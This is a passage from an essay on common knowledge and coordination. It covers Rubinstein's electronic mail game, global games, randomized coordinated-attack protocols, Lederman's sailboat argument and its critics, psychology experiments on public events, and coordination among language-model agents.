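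Under one rule, Ann goes whenever the restaurant is open, and Ben goes whenever he has received a message. This is an exact equilibrium, even *ex post*, without automatic answers, but only an *ex ante* approximate equilibrium with them. Before Ann knows whether the restaurant is open, she expects to gain only about 0.005 by planning to stay home if she hears nothing back. But once she has heard nothing back, she expects to lose 0.51 by going. The rule would therefore suit machines that carry out what their designer decided in advance, but not people who reconsider at the last moment.

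The required p depends on the payoffs. If each person gains g by meeting and loses l by going alone, each must be more than l/(g + l) sure that the other will go. For a gain of 1 and a loss of 2, that is 2/3. For a gain of 1 and a loss of 200, it is about 0.995, so sending one message with a 99% chance of arriving is no longer enough, but sending two copies is.

The size of the group matters too. Suppose Ann invites 100 people, the dinner fails unless they all come, and each invitation independently has a 1% chance of getting lost. Someone who gets an invitation can be only about 37% confident (0.99⁹⁹) that all the others got theirs. Cédric Paternotte argues that the ordinary idea of common knowledge is really a form of common p-belief, and that a limited number of messages can therefore be enough for coordination. He accepts that such common belief becomes less robust as more people share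 it.

### When everyone's information is slightly inaccurate

Small measurement errors can have the same effect as lost messages. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed this in 1993 with what they called global games, in which each player observes the payoffs with a slight private error.

Suppose the value of the dinner, v, varies from day to day. Going is worth v to each person if they both go, and v − 3 to someone who goes alone. (When v is 1, these are the payoffs of 1 and −2 from before.) If v is below 0, staying home is best whatever the other person does. If v is above 3, going is best, even alone. If v is common knowledge and lies between 0 and 3, there is one equilibrium in which both go and another in which both stay home.

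Now suppose instead that each person gets a private reading of v that is wrong by at most 0.01, and that beforehand all values of v in a wide range are equally likely. Someone whose reading is t then thinks the other person's reading is equally likely to be above or below t.

1. Anyone with a reading below 0 stays home.
2. Someone with a reading of 0 thinks there is a 50% chance that the other has a lower reading and will stay home. Going is worth at most 0 − 1.5 to her, so she stays home too.
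3. More generally, if everyone with a reading below t stays home, going is worth at most t − 1.5 to someone with a reading of t. As long as t is below 1.5, she also stays home, so the argument climbs to 1.5.
4. The same argument works downwards from 3. If everyone with a reading above t goes, going is worth at least t − 1.5 to someone with a reading of t, so everyone with a reading above 1.5 goes.

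This leaves only one equilibrium, in which people go if their reading is above 1.5 and stay home if it is below. When v is 1, they have about 50 levels of mutual knowledge that the dinner is worth having, but they stay home. More accurate readings add levels but don't move the threshold.

The surviving equilibrium is the one game theorists call risk-dominant. In a symmetric game like this, it is the one in which each player does what she would do if she thought the other was equally likely to go or stay. With payoffs of 1 and −2, she would stay home, and the automatic answers leave Ann and Ben almost exactly this uncertain about each other.

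Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin applied the idea to currency crises in 1998. Selling a currency is profitable only if enough other speculators sell it too. If the state of the economy is common knowledge, there may be one equilibrium with an attack on the currency and another without. If speculators have slightly different information about the economy, only one equilibrium remains.

In *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004), Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels tested this in the laboratory. Participants chose between a safe payment and a risky option that paid only if enough others chose it too. In some sessions everyone saw the same accurate figure for the risky option's value, and in others each participant saw a slightly inaccurate private figure.

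In both kinds of session, participants mostly chose the risky option when the figure was above some threshold, and behaviour differed only slightly between the two kinds. With private figures, the thresholds were closer to the theory's prediction. With a shared figure, participants were somewhat more willing to take the risk, which brought them closer to the equilibrium with the highest payoffs. In *Uncommon Knowledge*, Lederman cites the study as evidence that coordination is harder without public information, but by less than theory predicts.

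### Attacking at random

Sending one message works well when messages get lost by chance. It fails against an enemy who can choose which messengers to stop, because he will stop that one and General A will attack alone. In 1996, George Varghese and Nancy Lynch found a protocol that limits this risk, provided the enemy has to choose which messengers to stop without knowing how the generals' random choices turn out.

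The generals exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds, R, and then decide whether to attack. If either is unwilling to attack, neither may attack. If both are willing and every message arrives, both must attack. In all other cases, the probability that only one attacks must be at most some small number.

For two generals, the protocol works as follows:

1. Before the first round, General A secretly picks a random whole number from 1 to R, called the key, and includes it in his messages.
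2. Each general keeps track of his level. He starts at 0, moves to 1 when he hears from the other, and moves to n + 1 when he learns that the other has reached n.
3. After the last round, a general attacks if he knows the key, knows that both are willing, and has a level at least as high as the key.

The two levels never differ by more than one. Suppose the enemy's choices leave A at level 40 and B at level 39. Only A attacks if the key is 40, and the generals agree if it is anything else. With 100 rounds, the probability of a lone attack is therefore at most 1%. If the enemy cuts off all communication halfway through, both generals attack about half the time.

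Reducing the risk to 1% takes 100 rounds, and reducing it to 0.1% takes 1,000. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026) proved in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* that no protocol can do better. Varghese and Lynch had shown only that the risk over R rounds must be at least 1/(R + 1). The new proof raises this bound to 1/R, which Varghese and Lynch's protocol attains.

The proof compares two runs in which both generals are willing to attack. In the first, no message arrives, so A must not attack, because he cannot rule out that B is unwilling. In the second, every message arrives, so A must attack. A chain of runs connects the two. For each pair of neighbouring runs in the chain, one of the generals cannot tell them apart, so he must attack with the same probability in both. Within any one run, the generals' probabilities of attacking can differ by at most the permitted risk, or one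 of them would attack alone too often. A's probability has to rise from 0 to 1 in R stages, by no more than the permitted risk in each, so the risk must be at least 1/R.

Lehnherr and Rajsbaum also show that a general is at level n if he knows Eⁿ⁻¹φ but not Eⁿφ, where φ describes which generals are willing. The generals thus act on a finite level of knowledge, which the original impossibility proof rules out for any protocol without random choices. If they had agreed to attack at level 40, the enemy would know which messenger to stop, but because the key is random, he has to guess.

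The bound applies when an adversary can stop every message. If at least one message gets through in each round, the same proof method shows only that the risk cannot fall faster than 3⁻ᴿ, so extra rounds might reduce the risk far more.

The figure of 1/R is also *ex ante*. A general who finds that his level exactly equals the key knows that the other general may be one level below it. If he is free to reconsider, he may not want to attack.

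### What is wrong with staying home?

According to Rubinstein, the electronic mail game shows how different many levels of mutual knowledge can be from common knowledge. Fagin and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the coordinated attack problem and describe common knowledge as a prerequisite for everyday coordination and agreement.

But Rubinstein found the result hard to believe, and asked whether someone would really stay home after 17 messages. In experiments with closely related games, many people go after only a few messages. If they are being reasonable, the argument that they should stay home is flawed.

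One appealing response is to reject any theory of rationality that implies two people can't arrange dinner because their phones confirm each message. However, each step of the argument is an ordinary calculation of expected value, and it isn't obvious which step to give up.

Perhaps people ignore the exact number of messages. Suppose Ann and Ben treat five messages and fifty alike, and go if their own phone has sent at least five. If Ann's phone has sent at least five, there is a 99% chance that Ben's has too, so her expected payoff from going is 0.97. This may well describe what people do, but it doesn't help Ann if she sees that her phone has sent exactly five, because she is back to roughly even odds that Ben will go.

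Lederman accepts the calculations but rejects their assumption that the players have common knowledge of their rationality. Step 3 relies on Ann being certain that Ben is rational, step 4 relies on Ben being certain that she is certain of this, and each further step adds a level. A player can be rational without any of these certainties. In an example from the thesis, an angel visits each general separately and truthfully tells him that the other will attack. Each can then rationally attack, even if he has no idea what the other believes.

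The proof that the generals must have common belief that they are attacking relies on the same assumption. Lederman calls a general rational if he attacks only when he believes that the other will attack. If it is common belief that both are rational in this sense, and that each believes he is attacking whenever he is, then they attack only if they have common belief that they are attacking. Lederman proves that this conclusion no longer follows if they have only a finite level of mutual belief in their rationality, however high. Two generals who have never met might lack common belief in their rationality because each wonders whether the other is a fanatic who would attack regardless, or whether the other suspects him of being one.

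Lederman also builds a model of this kind for the electronic mail game. With a loss rate of 1%, it works like this:

1. Suppose Ben thinks there is a 60% chance that Ann is impulsive and goes whenever the restaurant is open. Otherwise she is cautious and waits for an answer.
2. If his phone has sent one message, the probability that Ann will go is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4975, or about 0.80. This is above 2/3, so it is rational for him to go.
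3. Suppose Ann is in fact cautious, and thinks there is a 60% chance that Ben is the person just described. Otherwise he waits for one more message. By the same calculation, it is rational for her to go once she has received an answer.

The example works even if nobody is impulsive, as long as Ann thinks Ben may think that she is. Lederman notes that one can extend the model so that players have any finite level of certainty about each other's rationality and still go.

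One could try to restore the paradox by stipulating that the players have common belief in their rationality. Lederman replies that their staying home would then not be paradoxical, because the intuition is that people can reasonably go after a few messages, and people may not have that common belief. He also leaves open whether the paradox comes from some other assumption. For example, the proof about the generals also needs common belief that each general combines his beliefs correctly.

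Lederman cites "level-k" models as evidence that rationality is the right assumption to drop. In these models, currently the most popular explanation of how people behave in these experiments, each player reasons only a limited number of steps about the others. They support the claim that real players lack common knowledge of rationality, though a model can fit people's choices without describing how they think.

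People also go less often in the electronic mail game than after an ordinary announcement. In the thesis, Lederman suggests that players treat the game like a normal exchange of messages, but some notice that it is odd and become less sure what to expect. This explanation is plausible, but common p-belief would also explain the difference, because an announcement that nearly everyone hears gives a much higher p than the automatic answers do.

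Thomason replied to Lederman in 2021. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objects to Lederman's reliance on a commonsense notion of rationality and thinks philosophers should instead study the reasoning that leads people to individual and shared attitudes.

Lederman's solution also needs a large doubt about rationality at some level. In the example, Ben would stay home if he thought Ann had less than about a 34% chance of being impulsive. If it is common knowledge that neither player gives the other more than a 1 in 3 chance of being irrational, every step of the original argument still holds, and the rational players never go. The large doubt can be many levels up, in what Ann thinks Ben thinks about her. The solution is therefore more convincing for two generals who have never met than for two old friends with reliable phones.

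## Do people who see the same thing have common knowledge of it?

Ann and Ben had trouble arranging dinner because they were apart. If they had walked past the restaurant together and seen that it was open, neither would have needed to send a message. The usual view is that seeing it together would give them common knowledge that it was open, but Lederman argues that even perfect reasoners would not have common knowledge in this case.

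### Why being present together seems to be enough

Clark and Marshall approached the question through language in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge*. Suppose Ann and Ben both read in the early edition of the newspaper that *A Day at the Races* is showing at the Roxy tonight. The late edition corrects this to *Monkey Business*. Ben circles the correction, and Ann later sees his circle, but Ben doesn't know that she has. Ann now knows which film is showing and knows that Ben knows. If she asks him whether he has seen the film showing at the Roxy tonight, he will probably still think she means *A Day at the Races*, because he thinks she has seen only the early edition.

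Clark and Marshall also construct cases in which Ann has a further level of knowledge and her question can still mislead Ben. She would seemingly have to check infinitely many conditions before speaking, yet people choose such phrases in seconds. Clark and Marshall propose that she normally relies on one piece of evidence, such as having read the correction with Ben.

In Schiffer's candle example, Ann has to assume that she and Ben are looking at the candle at the same time, that he is paying attention, and that he is rational and draws the conclusions she would draw in his place. She can then use Lewis's argument to reach any level she needs. She has to assume more when her evidence is weaker.

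### The claim under attack

Ordinary people might fall short of common knowledge simply because they stop reasoning after a few levels. Lederman therefore attacks a weaker claim in *Uncommon Knowledge*, a journal article with the same title as the thesis:

*If it is public among some agents that they are ideal reasoners, then anything else that is public among them is common knowledge.*

"Public" here informally means out in the open. When two friends stop to look at a street carnival, the carnival is public between them, but a childhood memory it brings back to one of them is not. Lederman says that every systematic study of public information he knows of implies this claim or the matching claim about common belief. If the claim is false, limited reasoning is not the only obstacle to common knowledge.

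### The sailboat

Roman and Columba are ideal reasoners on a game show. They can see each other's faces and the stage. The hosts show them a toy boat with a 100 cm mast, then replace it with a boat chosen at random from boats of different sizes. If the new mast is taller than 100 cm and both players press their buttons, each wins $1,000. A player loses $100 for pressing alone or for pressing when the new mast is not taller. Today the new mast is 300 cm tall, so the fact that it is taller than the toy's is plainly public.

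People differ slightly in how tall things look to them. Suppose that if the mast looks a certain height to one player, then for all that player knows, it looks 1 cm shorter to the other. This gives a chain like the one for R and D's message:

| How tall it looks to Roman | How tall it looks to Columba | Who cannot tell this from the next row |
|---|---|---|
| 300 cm | 300 cm | Roman |
| 300 cm | 299 cm | Columba |
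| 298 cm | 299 cm | Roman |
| 298 cm | 297 cm | Columba |
| 296 cm | 297 cm | Roman |

After 200 steps, the chain reaches a situation in which the mast looks 100 cm tall to Roman. For all he knows in that situation, the mast is 100 cm tall, and this possibility is step 201. The players therefore lack level-201 mutual knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm, so they lack common knowledge of it.

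Lederman's formal version uses steps of 3% instead of 1 cm. He assumes that people comparing two heights that differ by 3% judge correctly 80% of the time, which is not often enough to count as knowing. After 37 steps the mast looks about 97 cm tall, since 300 × 0.97³⁷ ≈ 97.2, and the players lack level 38. A different percentage would change only the length of the chain, which would be 110 steps at 1%.

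The argument has three premises, and each must itself be common knowledge between the players:

1. **Logic:** each player knows whatever follows from the things he or she knows, at least for the statements in the argument.
2. **No known illusion:** if the mast looks a certain height to a player, then for all that player knows, it is that height.
3. **Ignorance of the other's view:** if the mast looks a certain height to a player, then for all that player knows, it looks 3% shorter to the other.

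Lederman derives this common knowledge from the claim he is attacking. Before the game, the hosts publicly announce that both players are ideal reasoners and teach them the relevant facts about perception. These facts are now public, so the claim implies that they are common knowledge. But the premises then imply that the players lack common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm, which is also public. A defender of the claim has to reject a premise or explain why teaching it publicly could not make it public.

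Some readers may doubt that a mast looks exactly 299 cm tall to anyone. In another version, each player writes down an estimate of the mast's height, and the closest estimate wins a small prize. A player who writes 300 cannot rule out that the other wrote 299.

### Knowing one's own mind

The argument resembles one by the philosopher Timothy Williamson about a single person with inexact eyesight. Suppose she knows that the mast is not 100 cm tall. She also knows that if it were 101 cm, she could not tell that it wasn't 100. If she always knew that she knew something whenever she knew it, she could work out that the mast isn't 101 cm, then that it isn't 102, and so on up to 300, its actual height. Williamson concludes that people can know something without knowing that they know it.

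Many philosophers reject that conclusion. Some hold that knowing a fact and knowing that one knows it are not really separate. This does not answer Lederman, because his argument never requires either player to be unsure about their own state of mind. In the table, the mast looks the same to Roman in any two rows he cannot tell apart, and the same is true of Columba. Lederman also constructs a model in which all the premises are true and it is common knowledge that each player knows that they know whatever they know. Roman is ignorant only about Columba, and his knowing a fact is clearly different from her knowing that he knows it, since she might not even know that he exists.

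### How far the argument reaches

The original examples of public facts were not about exact heights. People can recognise a carnival even if its colours look slightly different to each of them. Lederman replies that the same kind of chain can be built from small differences in width, curvature and colour together. The boat looks slightly more distorted at each step, until it looks like a large piece of canvas hanging from a pole. The players therefore lack common knowledge that it is a sailboat. A similar chain of small differences in volume and pitch leads from a spoken announcement to an animal's noise.

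Another chain changes how Roman himself looks to Columba until, for all they commonly know, he is a rock. Since rocks know nothing, at some level the players lack mutual knowledge that Roman knows anything, and one level higher they have no mutual knowledge of any fact.

Lederman accepts that this doesn't prove that people never have common knowledge, because hardly anyone has had the public lesson in perception that the premises require. He takes it as a reason to explore the hypothesis that they never do. The longer chains are also less secure than the one about height, because they assume that some variation in appearances remains whatever else the players have seen, heard or remembered, and that this variation can lead all the way from a man to a rock. Lederman calls this plausible, but psychologists haven't measured it.

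The argument is compatible with a weaker account of publicity. With 3% steps, one could say that whatever is public is level-4 mutual knowledge, or mutual knowledge of any other level below 37, without contradicting the sailboat case.

### Can Roman know how the mast looks to Columba?

Daniel Immerman challenged the third premise in 2022. He argued that a person can know that something doesn't look slightly different to someone else than it does to her, and that such cases are widespread.

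A single exception can be enough to stop the chain. Suppose it were common knowledge that the mast looks taller than 200 cm either to both players or to neither. Then a chain that starts at 300 cm could not get below 200 cm. But if the mast looked 200.1 cm tall to Roman, he would have to know that it didn't look 199.9 cm tall to Columba, and it is hard to see how he could know that. The same problem arises at any other height.

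Background knowledge could provide an exception. Suppose the hosts own only two boats, with masts of 50 cm and 300 cm, and nobody ever misjudges a mast by more than 10 cm. If the mast they see looks 290 cm tall to Roman, he knows that it is the 300 cm mast, so he knows that it doesn't look any shorter than 290 cm to Columba. If these facts about the boats and the errors are common knowledge, then it is also common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm.

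But the players would have to learn about the boats somehow. If the hosts told them, Lederman could apply his chain of reasoning to the sound of the hosts' voices. Immerman's objection is therefore more convincing when people already have some common knowledge than as an account of how they first get it.

### Reasons to believe

In *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, Bozdag and Roy (2025) accept that the players lack common knowledge in the usual sense. But they argue that Lewis's definition, which is about reasons to believe, is a better account of what it means for a fact to be public. Roman can have a reason to believe that the mast is 300 cm tall without ruling out that it is 299 cm.

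The model begins with a central situation in which the mast is 300 cm tall. Each player also considers it possible that the mast is slightly shorter or slightly taller, but has reason to think the central situation most plausible. In each of these less plausible situations, the other player considers two more situations possible, and so on outwards. A diagram of the model looks like a butterfly.

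A player knows something only if it is true in every situation the player considers possible, and a chain of these situations along one of the wings eventually reaches a mast shorter than 100 cm. To have reason to believe something, a player needs it to be true only in the most plausible situation, so every level of "Roman has reason to believe that Columba has reason to believe" leads back to the centre. Roman and Columba therefore have reason to believe, at every level, that the mast is taller than 100 cm.

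The players also have conditional reasons. For example, Roman has reason to believe that if the mast were 299 cm tall, Columba would have reason to believe that it was about that height. Bozdag and Roy add a butterfly for each possible height to represent these reasons. They don't give either player reason to believe that the mast is short, because neither has reason to believe the "if" part.

This explains how a fact can be public without being common knowledge, but the model makes too much public. Roman and Columba also have reason to believe, at every level, that the mast is exactly 300 cm tall, and two people looking at a stage would not normally say that the exact height was public between them. Bozdag and Roy don't offer the model as a general account of reasons, so a better account might avoid this result. They leave other cases, including the coordinated attack, to future work.

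*Common Knowledge and Experience in Social Space* favours a related view, that people who perceive something together can know directly from experience that it is out in the open. If such knowledge implies every level of mutual knowledge, the sailboat example is as much a problem for this view as for the usual one. If it doesn't, the view no longer includes the claim that Lederman attacks.

Lederman doubts that publicity needs an analysis. He sees little reason to think that people listening to a conversation and people looking around on a walk share one particular pattern of attitudes.

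### Taking things for granted

In *Common Knowledge, Common Attitudes, and Social Reasoning*, Thomason (2021) defends common belief rather than common knowledge. On his account, a person believes what she takes for granted while making a particular decision, and how readily she takes something for granted depends on the risk. For example, he normally believes that his accountant has received his email. If he realises that a lost message would mean a large fine, he stops believing it and asks for confirmation. If he then hears that the deadline has moved, he believes it again, although he has no new evidence that the email arrived.

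People can take one another's beliefs for granted in the same way. If Ann believes something and notices nothing abnormal, she assumes by default that Ben believes it too and that he assumes the same about her. She drops these assumptions if, for example, he seems not to have heard.

By the fixed-point definition of common belief, if Roman and Columba each believe that the mast is taller than 100 cm, and each believe that this is common belief between them, then it is common belief. Two people can therefore make this conclusion true by both jumping to it. Ideal reasoners who keep every possibility open would not do so, so Thomason's defence doesn't save the claim about them, but it does offer a way for ordinary people to have common belief.

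Thomason also suspects that the sailboat argument is a disguised sorites paradox. If a mast that looks 300 cm tall to someone also looks 299.9 cm tall to her, and so on, then it looks every height to her at once, which is absurd. But each step of Lederman's argument adds another "for all she knows", so he never concludes that the mast looks short to anyone. R and D's messages produced the same kind of chain without any vague appearances.

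Thomason then considers a version that he agrees is nothing like the sorites. Two players each receive a whole number and know only that the numbers are consecutive. One gets 2 and the other gets 3. The player with 3 thinks the other may have 4. If he did have 4, he would think that she may have 5, and so on. So there is no number, however large, that they commonly believe to be at least as high as both of theirs.

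He suggests that a player might still settle on 10, because it is a salient number or for no very good reason. This would work if both players settled on the same number. But if one chose 10 and the other 100, and they were rewarded for pressing a button only when both pressed, they could easily fail to coordinate on a question about 50. Taking things for granted is safer in the sailboat game, because the actual height is so far from the height that matters.

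### High probability instead of knowledge

Another reply replaces common knowledge with common p-belief. The sailboat argument requires the players to combine what they know, and high probabilities don't combine the same way.

Lederman answers with a probabilistic version of the argument. Its main premise is that Roman can't be very confident that the mast looks even almost as tall to Columba as it does to him. For example, if it looks 300 cm tall to him, he assigns a probability below p to its looking taller than 299 cm to her. If the players are commonly certain of this and of similar versions of the other premises, they lack common p-belief that the mast is taller than 100 cm.

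This works only if p is high. Suppose that all boat heights are about equally likely, and that the players are as likely to overestimate a height as to underestimate it. Let X be the event that the mast looks taller than 200 cm to both players. If it looks only just taller than 200 cm to Roman, he thinks there is a probability of about 1/2 that it looks taller than 200 cm to Columba. The players therefore have common p-belief in X for p up to about 1/2, but not much higher.

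Common p-belief at 1/2 is more than enough in Lederman's own game. With $1,000 to gain and $100 to lose, a player who is sure that the mast is tall enough should press if the probability that the other player will press is above 1/11, or about 9%. If the loss were $10,000, that probability would have to be above about 91%, and common p-belief at 1/2 would be too weak.

Lederman's more general objection is that theorems which make common p-belief look useful usually assume common certainty of other things, such as the players' payoffs, priors and rationality. A theorist who accepts those assumptions has little reason to reject common certainty as a premise. If common certainty is as rare as the sailboat example suggests, the theorems rarely apply. The calculation about X is open to the same objection, because it assumes that both players know the payoffs and how often people misjudge heights.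 Lederman knows of no compelling argument for common p-belief that assumes only common p-belief.

### Does common knowledge require certainty?

Abram Demski argues in *Contra Common Knowledge* that common knowledge never occurs. If a fact is common knowledge, everyone knows that it is. Someone with the slightest doubt that the fact is common knowledge doesn't know that it is, so one person's doubt is enough to prevent common knowledge. And nobody can be completely certain that everyone saw an event and was paying attention.

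Demski's argument is valid if knowing something means having ruled out every situation in which it is false, as in the formal definition. But by that standard, Roman doesn't know that there is a mast in front of him, since he could be dreaming. The argument therefore counts against nearly all knowledge of the world. Lederman's argument is more specific, because it is consistent with Roman and Columba knowing a great deal about the mast and about themselves.

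Demski and commenters on the post discuss a less strict reading. In everyday speech, "knowledge" might mean true belief with a probability of at least p, where p is higher when more is at stake. "Common knowledge" would then mean common p-belief. Demski worries that this reading misleads newcomers. They read in the literature that common knowledge requires an event that everyone sees at once, but a single reliable message can create common p-belief.

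One commenter joked that common knowledge must be even harder to get now, because the person you are talking to may have read the post and started to have doubts.

### The cup on the desk

Demski also questions the way the standard models represent information. They treat "cannot tell apart" as dividing the situations into cells, which requires three things:

- **Reflexivity:** nobody ever rules out the actual situation.
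- **Symmetry:** if someone in the first situation cannot rule out the second, then in the second she cannot rule out the first.
- **Transitivity:** if she cannot tell the first from the second, or the second from the third, she cannot tell the first from the third.

Transitivity fails for someone who can't distinguish two positions of a cup on a desk that are less than a centimetre apart. If it held, she couldn't tell one end of the desk from the other, because a series of tiny steps connects them. Reflexivity fails for anyone who miscalculates and rules out the truth. Symmetry may fail for dreams, since someone who is awake can perhaps tell that she isn't dreaming, even though a dreamer often can't tell that she isn't awake.

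A theorist can make indistinguishability transitive in the cup example by including in each situation's description both where the cup is and where it appears to be. Two situations are then indistinguishable if the cup appears in exactly the same place in both. The table for Roman and Columba works this way. The solution assumes that people always know exactly how things appear to them, which is the kind of self-knowledge Williamson doubts.

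Common knowledge would still be meaningful without the three conditions, because the fixed-point definition and the test with chains still work if each step leads to a situation that someone cannot rule out. But it would be even harder to attain. Without transitivity, one person looking at a cup can take all the steps of a chain alone, whereas the chain in the sailboat example needed two people. Some of the theory would also need new proofs. Demski notes that Dov Samet proved a version of Aumann's agreement theorem without symmetry, though it still needs the other two conditions.

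### Programs that receive the same data

The sailboat argument doesn't apply to two programs that are certain to receive identical data. Suppose that in every run, both get the same file at the same moment. A program whose file gives the mast's height as 300 cm knows that the other's file gives the same height. Lederman's third premise is therefore false in this case, and the contents of the file are common knowledge. If the file might reach one program slightly later than the other, the arguments about timing apply instead.

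Digital sensors don't give two robots common knowledge of a measurement unless both robots have identical data. Suppose each robot measures the mast with its own sensor and rounds to the nearest centimetre. Their readings can differ by 1 cm. A robot that reads 300 cannot rule out that the other reads 299, a robot that reads 299 cannot rule out 298, and so on down to 100 in 200 steps, just as with people who write down their estimates. If instead one robot takes the measurement and both are certain to receive it together, they have common knowledge of the reading, though the reading may be wrong.

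The cup is not a problem for programs either, if a designer counts two situations as indistinguishable to a program whenever its stored data is exactly the same in both. This relation is reflexive, symmetric and transitive. A program can still work out the implications of its data incorrectly, so its conclusions may differ from what the designer says it knows.

Demski's argument still applies if the designer allows for a small chance of error. Suppose each copy of the file has a one in a billion chance of undetected corruption, independently of the other. Neither program can rule out that the other's copy is different, so the contents are no longer common knowledge. When both copies arrive intact, the programs still have common p-belief about the contents, with p within a few billionths of 1.

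## What do people and language-model agents rely on in practice?

Lederman's argument concerns what ideal reasoners could know about a sailboat. Psychologists have tested what ordinary people rely on when deciding whether to risk a joint task, and what they think two people know after seeing something together. Computer scientists have begun running similar tests on language-model agents. In these agents, a language model reads a text, called its context, and produces the next action.

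### The loudspeaker and the messenger

In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, Thomas and colleagues (2014) gave people a choice between a safe solo task and a more profitable joint task that failed if their partner didn't join in. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or something smaller alone. Ann and Ben faced much the same choice about dinner.

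Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative* reports four experiments, with 1,033 participants in total, that varied how partners learned what a joint task would pay. Either each partner found out separately, a messenger told them both, or a loudspeaker announced it. More people attempted the joint task after the loudspeaker announcement than in either other condition.

Thomas and colleagues concluded that people treat common knowledge as a distinct category and take it as grounds for coordinating. But the loudspeaker may simply have made participants more confident that their partner would join in, as common p-belief would predict. Or participants may have responded to the public announcement without thinking about their partner's knowledge.

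De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) raise this last possibility in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, although Pinker also worked on the 2014 study. Corals use the full moon to time the release of their eggs and sperm, so a public signal can coordinate creatures that don't think about one another's minds.

*Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life* (De Freitas, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) reviews follow-up studies on innuendo, charity, moral condemnation, bystanders and other topics. In the innuendo studies, people were more likely to think two speakers had several levels of knowledge about an awkward fact if one had blurted it out than if he had only strongly hinted at it. Among the charity studies, *Maimonides' Ladder* (De Freitas, DeScioli and colleagues) reports that people consider a gift more charitable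 if neither donor nor recipient knows who the other is than if the donor knows who will receive it.

Common knowledge of an emergency can make each bystander less likely to help. An article in Behavioral Scientist explains this with the Volunteer's Dilemma, a game in which one volunteer is enough but everyone would prefer that someone else volunteer. Suppose anyone who helps loses 1, and everyone loses 10 if nobody helps. Someone who thinks she is the only witness should help. If the emergency is common knowledge, there is an equilibrium in which everyone helps with the same probability, and each person faces a 1 in 10 chance that none of the others helps. Each person then helps 90% of the time when there are two witnesses but only about 23% of the time when there are ten, and the chance that nobody helps rises from 1% to about 8%.

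### Which levels people keep track of

The 2026 experiments asked what people infer from a public event. In the first, 60 participants read stories about two characters, Edward and Sally. One story was about a car crash in front of the garden they share, and it had three versions:

- **Public:** Edward and Sally are talking in the garden when the crash happens in front of them.
- **Asymmetrical:** Edward sees the crash. Sally's roommate phones her to tell her about it and mentions that Edward saw it.
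- **Reciprocal:** the roommate then also tells Edward about the phone call.

Participants rated from 1 to 100 how certain they were that Edward was having various thoughts, such as "Sally knows I'm aware of the car crash". In the public versions of the stories, the average rating was 87.7 for the event itself, 76.2 for a thought with two levels of knowledge, 74.1 for four and 72.5 for six. Ratings for the nested thoughts were much lower in the other versions, though participants still credited Edward with more levels than the stories justified.

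De Freitas and colleagues also wrote a sentence with 18 levels. Because nobody could be expected to follow it, participants chose which of three commentators they agreed with. The first thought that Edward and Sally had the knowledge however many levels were added, the second thought that they didn't, and the third thought there was no way to tell. In the public versions, 63.3% agreed with the first commentator, compared with 23.3% in the asymmetrical versions.

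The second experiment used cartoons of two security guards who see a student spill coffee in a library. Of its 57 participants, 89.5% agreed with the first commentator when the guards stood in the open and could see each other, and 17.5% agreed when the guards were in different aisles and could not see each other. The researchers admit that two of them made a similar mistake while designing this experiment, crediting a character with one level of knowledge too many until the third noticed.

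These results suggest that people track a few levels and treat a public event as a reason to accept the rest. This is close to Lewis's account, since participants were judging what the characters had reason to believe. But a participant could agree with the first commentator by following a simple rule, such as "if it happened in front of both of them, they both know that they know", without considering any particular level.

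The experiments don't show that the characters, or real people in their position, have common knowledge. In the sailboat example with 3% steps, the argument allows that Roman and Columba have all 18 levels, but they lack level 38, so the first commentator would be wrong about them. De Freitas and colleagues also count common p-belief as "common knowledge". Nobody in these two experiments had to coordinate with anyone, so it is unclear whether people in the loudspeaker condition joined in because they made this inference.

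### Why a shared prompt looks like common knowledge

Language-model agents, unlike people, can have exactly the same instructions. If a designer puts the line "the budget is $1,000" in every agent's prompt in every run, every agent has that line whenever it acts. By the definition for distributed systems, this makes the line common knowledge from the start, like the number of processors.

However, an agent may not use this knowledge. A language model can overlook a line in a long prompt, and an agent that isn't told the others have the same instructions may act as if they don't.

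Much of what a team needs to share comes up only after the run has started. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studies teams in which each agent has its own context and cannot see another's reasoning or conversations. The agents exchange information only through messages and a shared folder of files.

An agent in one of these teams knows only what it has read, so a shared folder doesn't give the team common knowledge the way a single shared memory does for processors. If the manager changes a plan that a coder read an hour ago, the coder doesn't know about the change, and the manager doesn't know whether the coder has read the file again. The manager could send a message about the change, but agents that work at their own pace read messages at uncertain times, so the two would be in the same position as R and D.

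Even two agents with identical contexts can make different decisions, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. MACKRL's agents avoided this problem by sharing a random seed.

Agents can also read the same message differently. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026), language models played a small version of the card game Hanabi. In a typical failure, the player who received a hint assumed they should play every card it pointed to, but the player who gave the hint did not assume this.

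Meanings can also change during a long task. Suppose two coding agents call a module "finished" once they have written it, and one later gets an instruction that only tested modules count. They then mean different things by the word, and neither can read the other's context to find out why.

### Sharing a learning rule instead of a policy

Agents from different developers may not even share a prompt. Zero-shot coordination means coordinating successfully with a partner that an agent has not trained with and had no chance to agree on a policy with. Hayler and colleagues mention a video of two Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each waiting for the other to go. Waiting works well when the other driver is an assertive human, but not when both cars wait.

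In the standard training method, self-play, an agent practises with copies of itself. The copies can settle on any convention that works, and another developer's agents may have settled on a different one. This is the same problem as the two unlabelled buttons for paperclips and staples, except that no designer can choose both agents' policies.

Hengyuan Hu and colleagues proposed a solution called Other-Play in 2020. They asked which learning rule independent designers should agree on before they know which games their agents will play, and chose one that respects the symmetries of the game. If swapping two labels leaves the game unchanged, the agents must not use a policy that depends on which label is which.

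A later game, Cat and Dog, shows the effect of this. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and a wall separates her from Bob. The two share all rewards.

1. Alice can end the game for a reward of 1, remove the wall at a cost of 5 so that Bob sees the animal, or send a free signal by turning a light on or leaving it off.
2. Bob can then guess the animal, for 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or decline to guess for 0.5.

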